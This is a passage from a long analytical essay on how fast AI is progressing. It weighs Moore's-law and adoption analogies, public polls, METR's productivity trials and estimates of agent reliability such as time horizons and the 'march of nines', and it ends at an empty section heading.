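Some writers convert a gain from AI into years of computer progress under Moore's law. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a November 2024 example from Matt Webb, who used generative AI to cut a development job from four days to 20 minutes and equated this with computers getting ten years better overnight. Counting eight-hour days, the job went 96 times faster, or about 6.6 doublings. That is ten years of progress if computers double in power every 18 months, but 13 years if they double every 24 months, the usual figure.

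Webb's comparison at least starts from something people care about, the time a job takes. But it uses only one job, which probably suited the tool, and AI might save no time on a job it does badly. The comparison also assumes that a chip with twice as many transistors would have halved the programmer's working time. Most of those four days presumably went on thinking and typing, which a faster chip would do little to speed up.

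In early 2026, the pseudonymous blogger affablyevil tried a longer comparison in *AI Progress In Cell Phones (Shortpost)*. Multiplying processor speed by the number of cores, affablyevil calculated that phones became about 1,000 times better in the 30 years from IBM's Simon of 1994 to the iPhone 16. The blogger wrote that the computation used to train OpenAI's models also rose 1,000-fold in the three years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, as if the Simon had turned into the iPhone 16 in that time. But the post's own figures, 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, give a rise of about 330-fold, which is equivalent to 25 years of progress at the phones' rate.

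A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that the analogy compares two different kinds of measure. Processor speed describes a finished product, while training computation describes how much work went into making a model. A company can increase training computation by buying more chips or running them for longer, and a model trained with ten times the computation isn't ten times as good in any agreed sense. The post also compares someone who last tried AI two months ago to someone with a five-year-old smartphone. That implies AI is advancing 30 times as fast as phones, which is three times the ratio in the main analogy.

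AI progress has a faster doubling rate than Moore's law but a much shorter record. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), by the business professor Ethan Mollick, counts eight doublings of METR's time horizon between GPT-4 and the spring of 2026, when the models outgrew the old task suite. Those doublings took about three years, whereas transistor counts would need 16. But eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256, while doubling every two years for four decades multiplies it by about a million.

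### Adoption compared with the personal computer and the internet

Adoption looks like a fairer comparison, because users can be counted the same way for any technology. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*, a news agency's summary of Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, states that generative AI reached 53% of the population in three years. Personal computers and the internet took roughly 7 to 15 years to reach similar levels. Even at face value, these figures mean that generative AI was adopted about 2.3 to 5 times as fast, which is less than the seven times implied by "dog years".

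Qazinform's summary doesn't specify which population the 53% refers to or how often people must use the technology to count. A student who once asked a chatbot for a recipe and a programmer who runs agents all day could both be among the 53%. Families that bought a personal computer in the 1980s made a far larger commitment than either. By contrast, only one in 40 ChatGPT users paid for it in 2025 (20 million of 800 million), according to figures from the investor Mary Meeker reported by TechRadar.

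The ratio also depends on the starting date. If Stanford's three years run from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they leave out the time when the technology existed but few people could easily use it. Dale points out that GPT-3, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had been available since June 2020. Starting there adds 29 months and lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.8. Histories of the personal computer and the internet have the same problem, since both existed for years in forms that only enthusiasts or researchers used.

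Most of the remaining advantage comes from the computers and internet connections that people already had. An early computer owner had to buy a machine, and an early internet user needed both a computer and a connection. ChatGPT was a free web page that, as Dale writes, anyone with an internet connection could open, with no skill beyond ordinary browsing. It had a million users within five days. People often compare this with the two and a half months Instagram took to reach a million downloads and the three and a half years Netflix took to reach a million subscribers. These figures count different decisions: signing up for a free website, installing an app and subscribing to a film service.

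Meeker's comparison with Google has a similar flaw. ChatGPT took two years to reach 365 billion searches a year and Google took nine, but few people were online when Google started in 1998. A better test would compare ChatGPT with another free web service launched in 2022, or compare how long each technology took to go from first use to daily use. Fast adoption is good evidence that many people thought the tools worth trying at almost no cost, but weak evidence about how fast the tools improve. Firms can also adopt the tools widely long before the firms' results change.

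### Speed and distance

These comparisons describe only speed, but software engineer Steve Newman argues that people also want to know how far AI has to go. In *AI is Racing Forward*, a late-2024 essay in Second Thoughts, he writes that people picture AI either as a speedboat crossing a lake or as a rowing boat whose tired occupant still has far to go. He prefers to picture a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is moving fast but has a long way to travel. Someone impressed by its speed and someone who doubts it will arrive soon can then both be right.

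Newman thinks people underestimate how far AI still has to go because they judge it on work that is easy to test, such as the bar exam, and don't consider tasks it can't yet attempt. His examples include writing a tightly plotted novel, sorting out an underperforming team and managing a room full of eight-year-olds. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, but it has never faced an opponent or played in a team.

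A reader replied under the essay that several of these tasks require access more than intelligence. An AI with a team's e-mails and chat history might diagnose its problems quite well, and one with two friends' old messages and photographs could reminisce with them. This is a fair criticism of the examples, and agents now get such access. The example of the novel has held up better. Newman expected models as advanced as "Claude 5 or o3" to do astonishing things and still be unable to write it. In October 2026 Mollick still called AI "quite a bad long-form writer", although in the same 30 months it had gone from terrible to superhuman at maths problems.

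The boat analogy also has a weakness, because readers will imagine the boat moving at a constant speed. If an ability grows tenfold a year, a goal that turns out to be 100 times further away than expected takes only two more years to reach, so underestimating the distance is a much smaller mistake than it would be at sea. Newman's argument holds only if some of the missing abilities won't emerge no matter how many times task length doubles. He thinks some won't, and cites OpenAI's o1, whose long chains of reasoning came from a new training method rather than larger models. But researchers did find that method, so the example also shows that such gaps can close.

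### What the phrases get right

The "dog years" comparison is most useful as a warning that knowledge of AI quickly goes out of date. Howard (2023), in *Someone else's thoughts on artificial intelligence*, quotes a writer who was embarrassed to find that his picture of AI had not changed in the year since ChatGPT first came out. A researcher told him, "You can fast forward through time by spending money." The writer had not used the newer, paid model, which reasoned and explained much better.

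Mollick's figures suggest that this happens even faster now. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year, from early 2023 to early 2024. Since then, 20 models have held the lead, for an average of roughly a month and a half each. The original GPT-4 has now been surpassed by 180 models, including 19 that run on a modern smartphone. The cost of one correct answer on a test of graduate-level science fell 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. Whatever the right "dog years" ratio is, a use of AI that a manager rejected as too expensive in 2024 may be affordable now.

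"Dog years" is a poor guide to which opinions are out of date, because a single ratio implies that all of AI's abilities improve at the same rate. Mollick's view of long novels written by AI would have needed little revision since 2024, while a view of AI's mathematics from that year would be useless. According to Qazinform's summary of the Stanford report, a Google model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such systems read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. The ratio also doesn't show what kind of progress was made, since seven years of change in one year could bring AI closer to doing a whole job or make it much better at the parts it already did well.

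## Why do people looking at the same systems perceive different speeds?

In an Associated Press-NORC poll released in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI's development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast", as did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over.

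All three answers compare AI's pace with the pace the respondent would like, so they combine a perception of speed with a judgment of whether it is welcome. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI "progresses fast on its own" but that the speed doesn't really bother her. Someone with her view could answer "about right" while perceiving the same speed as someone who answers "too fast." Pointer's article conflates perception with preference when it describes the under-30s' answer as a wish to slow the technology down.

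Other polls in 2026 found much the same overall. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were unsure. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% said it was advancing too quickly. This stability could reflect steady progress, but it could also reflect a public that has made up its mind about AI and pays little attention to its speed.

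The group differences vary more from poll to poll. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 22 percentage points in the AP-NORC poll but five in YouGov's. A poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reverses the age pattern, with over-65s more likely than under-30s to say "too fast". However, it asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, not its development. A question in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring perceived speed. In March, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

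### Underestimating exponential growth

People might be surprised by AI's pace because they underestimate exponential growth in general. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. In one version, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and participants estimated its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Across the experiments, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Participants made the same error with graphs as with numbers. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve their estimates, and neither did everyday experience with growth processes.

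Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same tendency outside the laboratory in 2020, when Americans they surveyed perceived the early growth in coronavirus cases as roughly linear. Instructions on how to avoid the mistake helped, unlike in 1975.

People could make the same mistake with METR's time horizon. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon rose by about half an hour a month, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Someone who extended that trend in a straight line would have expected about ten hours by September 2026. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, though uncertain, is about 40 hours. To that person, progress would seem to speed up with every release even if the doubling time never changed.

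Neither experiment tested expectations about AI. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics, which METR (2026) ran from February to April. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Repeating the previous year's growth would give 2.7 times if the increase were the same amount, or about 3.1 if it were the same factor, so the median forecast is below even linear growth. This resembles the error in the 1975 experiments, but the forecast may be correct, because the value of someone's work can level off while the tools keep improving, for instance if colleagues can't review the results any faster.

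### A chatbot's users and a coding agent's users

People also judge the pace of AI from very different experiences. In November 2025, 21% of US adults used AI daily for personal activities and 38% never did, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). At work, 23% used it daily and 45% never did. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. JetBrains surveyed professional developers a few months later and found that 90% used coding agents at least weekly. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast must therefore get that impression from news and conversation.

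Even regular users may notice little if their questions are easy. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), a newsletter article by Shakeel Hashim, relays a report that OpenAI increasingly found improvements to its models didn't matter to the average ChatGPT user. Someone who asks for a film recommendation gets a good answer from both the old model and the new one. Like a saturated benchmark, such questions are too easy to distinguish the models. Hashim writes that the year's advances were most noticeable in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, couldn't use. The longest time horizon METR had measured roughly quadrupled during 2025, yet much of that year's debate was about whether AI was slowing down.

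The release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 intensified that debate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD, and many users were disappointed. Some preferred the manner of the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn but restored for paying customers within days. On the first day, a fault in the software that chooses a model for each question made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

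METR's measurements put GPT-5 on the existing trend. On the January 2026 suite, its horizon is 1.8 times that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That implies a doubling time of about four and a half months, close to the 131 days that METR calculates for all leading models since 2023. GPT-5's horizon is also 61 times that of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, which implies a doubling about every five months. GPT-5's confidence interval is too wide to rule out a small slowdown or speed-up, but there is no sign in these figures that progress had stalled.

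The name GPT-5 encouraged people to expect a leap like the one to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released several models in between, including o1 and o3, and people who followed them had already seen most of the 61-fold gain. More frequent releases make each step smaller even when the overall pace is the same. Many of the disappointed users may still have been right about their own experience, because they cared about tone, writing or companionship, which METR's programming tasks don't measure.

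### Getting used to each advance

People's baseline for comparison also shifts as they get used to new capabilities. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, in under a year, reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to unremarkable tools that millions used daily. They argued that this normalisation makes it hard to keep an accurate view of how fast capabilities are growing, and they expected the following year's advances to get the same brief attention. To perceive the pace, people have to remember what the models couldn't do a year ago, which few of them write down.

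People also change what they count as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. For decades people regarded good chess as a sign of deep thought, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many dismissed the feat as fast calculation. A person who raises the standard after every success will always find AI about equally far from intelligence and may conclude that it has hardly progressed.

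Revising the standard after a machine meets it can be fair. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it showed that playing at the highest level doesn't require the general ability people had assumed it did. People deserve criticism when they revise the standard and then forget that the machine met the old one.

Others use a less demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2025 Hashim's newsletter quoted a commentator who declared that Claude Opus 4.5, used in the coding agent Claude Code, was already AGI, because "AGI is when a computer can use the computer". Hashim called such claims an overstatement. Under a definition that requires AI to do most jobs, AGI was still far off.

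### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, found that programmers who use AI every day were badly wrong about what it does for them, even though they should be the best judges of it.

The trial had 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done either with any AI tools the developer chose or without AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025. METR paid the developers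 $150 an hour. Developers reported their own times, and the researchers used screen recordings to check how they worked.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure was the percentage change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers expected an S of −24% before the study and estimated −20% after it. The measured value was +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119.

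Outside experts did worse. Thirty-four economics specialists predicted a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%, although they knew the study's design and some could earn money for accurate predictions.

The developers mostly knew which tasks would take long, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged the effect of AI. The recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead wrote prompts, waited, checked the output or did nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence on whether the developers were trading speed for ease.

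The trial's 16 developers are too few to represent the profession, and they knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could still have sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools have also changed so much since the trial that it no longer measures what AI can do. Its more lasting result is that users can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

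### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

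METR considers even these results unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, and another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

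This selection leaves out the largest savings. Suppose a developer has five tasks on which AI saves no time and five on which it cuts the work from 20 hours to two hours each. If she submits only the first five, the trial will show no benefit, although AI saves her 90 hours. The estimates are therefore probably a lower bound. The time spent on each task had also become harder to measure, because developers did other work while their agents were running.

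The follow-up makes it wrong to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models appear to give developers a material speed-up, but the trial can't show how large it is or whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. Their reluctance to give up AI is evidence that they value it, but the developers in the first trial also valued it, even though it slowed them down.

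A later METR experiment avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make one program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the difference between two models without relying on anyone's impression. But it covers only one task and can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

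### Newer models and higher estimates inside the companies

Employees of AI companies also use models that the public hasn't seen. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models in its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and whose training ended between July and October. An employee who had worked with Model 4 and a customer who had only the released models could disagree about the state of AI without either making a mistake.

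thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are counted. That goes slightly too far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had already given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure, which includes newer unreleased models, is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models strengthened the case, but the earlier estimate lies well within METR's interval.

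Employees' estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae gives 12 times as the upper end of the answers, not the average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company.

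To illustrate the second reason, suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five spent coding and five spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes about 5.4 weeks. A programmer can then truthfully report that she codes 12 times as fast, even though the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast.

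Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey, METR asked technical workers separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more worthwhile their work had become). The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display isn't worth a week's work if she would never have spent a week on it.

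METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or too sceptical.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had raised similar doubts. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and criticised its staff survey for using a small sample, for how it framed the questions and for counting a missing response as a "no". *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, questioned a later fourfold productivity figure and suggested that an outside party survey staff and managers instead.

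These reasons cast doubt on the size of the reported gains, but they don't show that there were no gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of his models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and that condition is hard to meet because AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five.

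### Reasons to stress one side

Much of what outsiders know about the pace of AI progress comes from companies that sell AI. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that month, possibly the largest ever. Fast progress makes a company's shares more attractive, so its employees and investors have a financial reason to emphasise it.

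However, a company can also have reasons to play down the pace of progress, such as avoiding regulation or keeping its methods from competitors. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its own investigation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's interest alone therefore doesn't show whether a particular statement overstates or understates the pace.

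Critics and campaigners have interests as well. Writers would lose credibility by announcing a breakthrough after years of saying the technology is near its limits, or by reporting a lull after warning of imminent danger. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds work on the risks of advanced AI. These interests affect which results critics and campaigners publicise, but do not make their arguments wrong. METR, however, published both the time-horizon chart cited as proof of rapid progress and the 2025 trial cited against it.

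## Why does an impressive prototype take so long to become a dependable product?

Many people judge the pace of AI progress from demonstrations, such as a video of a car driving itself or an agent building an app in minutes. A demonstration shows that a system has succeeded at least once on an input somebody chose, but a product has to succeed nearly every time on whatever inputs it encounters. Self-driving cars took about 40 years to go from an early demonstration to a service in a dozen American cities.

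### Showing the best attempt

Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. A presenter who films five attempts and shows the best one will almost always have a success to show. All five fail only 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24%, so at least one succeeds 99.8% of the time. A customer who needs five successes in a row will get them only 0.7⁵ of the time, or 17%. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds "pass@k", and the chance that all k succeed "pass^k". If p is the chance of success in one attempt,

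pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

These formulas assume that the system has the same chance of success on every task. If it always solves 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, repeating an attempt changes nothing, and both figures are 70%. Current agents fall somewhere between these two cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, this would have happened in only about 60%. A presenter may therefore gain more by choosing a suitable task than by filming many attempts at an unsuitable one.

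In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving itself through California. The opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the team had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken over during test runs. One car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy. The drive did happen, but viewers had no way of knowing about the preparation or the failed runs.

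### How small error rates add up

Long tasks need a very low error rate at each step. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is p^n. With 99% success per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. With 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time, even though 95% sounds high. To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent must get each step right 99.99% of the time.

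The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a substance, and its 50% time horizon, h, is its half-life. On a task of length t, the chance of success is

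S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days. To find the horizon for a stricter success rate p, multiply h by ln p / ln 0.5:

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
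| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 h 9 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 h 26 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 min |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 min 23 s |

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that take 16 hours or more, but a user who needs a 99% success rate can rely on it only for tasks of about 15 minutes. Someone who watches it finish two days' work would therefore have a very different impression of it from someone who relies on it for every routine job.

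Ord's formula seems to overestimate time horizons at high success rates. It implies that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but a later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives 19 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 15. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, while the formula gives at least 5 hours 9 minutes. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR first estimated its horizons at 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, where the formula gives 4 hours 40 minutes.

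### When agents repair their mistakes

Ord's formula fits best if the first error ends the attempt. But a programmer whose code crashes reads the error message and tries again, and agents increasingly do the same. If each of 20 steps goes wrong 5% of the time and no errors are repaired, an agent has a 36% chance of finishing correctly. If it notices and repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance rises to 82%. METR's researchers compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that GPT-4 tended to repeat its mistakes while the later model was much better at adapting after one.

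Human success rates don't follow the half-life formula either. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours, where a half-life of 1.5 hours would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, and that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

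A reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) allowed the failure rate to change over the course of a task. It used a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study when machine parts fail:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's formula. If k is above 1, the rate rises during the task, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the start of a task is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and suggested that people are better at correcting their errors. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate.

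Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data about as well as the logistic curve METR uses, but the two differ greatly at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and thinks much useful work requires a 99% success rate. The 14 minutes in the table is therefore a rough guide at best, and probably too high.

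The value of k can be below 1 even if agents never repair their errors. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. In the first hour, 28% of attempts fail. After ten hours, almost all the surviving attempts are on tasks with the longer half-life, and only 7% of them fail in the next hour. The overall failure rate falls, although the rate for each task is constant. Zhao proves that a curve such as METR's isn't enough to tell this mixture from a real decline within tasks.

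Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a version four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. According to Zhao, an analysis by Merlet Echavarría found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas a falling failure rate would make it more than four times shorter. Either early mistakes make later ones more likely, or long tasks are harder for agents minute for minute.

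Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task, and found some evidence against a fall for the five leading models in METR's original data. That evidence disappeared in the January 2026 data when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulties, which nobody can check from these data. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and programming for the preprint, although Zhao checked the results. Whether agents recover better or worse as a task goes on is still an open question. Zhao suggests testing this directly by giving agents the same task at several lengths and planting errors along the way.

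### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a rule of thumb for how much work it takes to make a product reliable. He called it the "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Getting from there to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%. Superagent (2025), a software company's blog, quotes him as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work", but explains this as each nine taking as much work as all the previous ones combined. If the first nine takes a year, five nines take five years by Karpathy's rule and 16 by Superagent's.

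Even by the milder rule, progress looks slower and slower to outside observers. The second nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%) adds nine percentage points to the success rate, the third adds 0.9 and the fourth 0.09. Someone who gives a system ten jobs a day sees a failure, on average, every day at 90%, every ten days at 99% and every 100 days at 99.9%. Each step removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, but a person who tries the system for an afternoon will probably not notice the later steps.

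Karpathy based his rule on his own experience as an engineer and gave no records of effort to support it. METR's data allow a partial test. Under Ord's formula, adding another nine of reliability on tasks of a given length requires a horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. That takes about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or one year if it doubles every 3.6 months. Every nine takes the same time, as Karpathy's rule would suggest, but this result follows from the shape of Ord's curve and steady doubling, not from measurements at 99% reliability.

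METR's time horizons at 80% and 50% success rose at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days, but 80% is below the first nine, which is 90%. Similar doubling times also don't imply similar amounts of work, because AI companies have spent far more on each generation of models than on the last. The rule is plausible for AI agents, but these data neither confirm nor refute it.

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is harder to verify than the last, even if it is no harder to achieve. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. Verifying 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.99% about 30,000. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't show that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, which is one reason developers often discover the remaining failures only after release.

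### Has reliability improved as fast as capability?

A Princeton University group that includes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan has tested whether newer models are more dependable. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), uses four qualities taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result on repeated runs, robust if it copes with small changes in wording or tools, predictable if its confidence matches its results, and safe if its errors do limited harm.

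The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors. Agents attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

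Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the overall reliability score, an average for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Newer models estimated their chance of success more realistically, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

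Safety, which the overall score excludes, improved more clearly. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

A newer model can be more useful than its predecessor but have a lower consistency score. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.16 if it succeeds 70% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A newer model that succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task its predecessor could never do therefore scores 0.16 on that task, while its predecessor scored 1.

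Reliability can seem flat in the Princeton study even though METR's 80% horizon has grown about as fast as its 50% horizon, because agents now succeed four times out of five on much longer tasks than before but are still erratic on tasks at the edge of their ability. The improvement matters more to a user than the erratic performance if she can keep to tasks well within the agent's range. That is hard when the agent can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

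Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of agents' work, and that a different scaffold could change the results. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate GPT-6 Astra. Work in real offices may be harder than the benchmarks, since Naam finds that 80% horizons (the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability) are far lower inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest.

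### Self-driving cars

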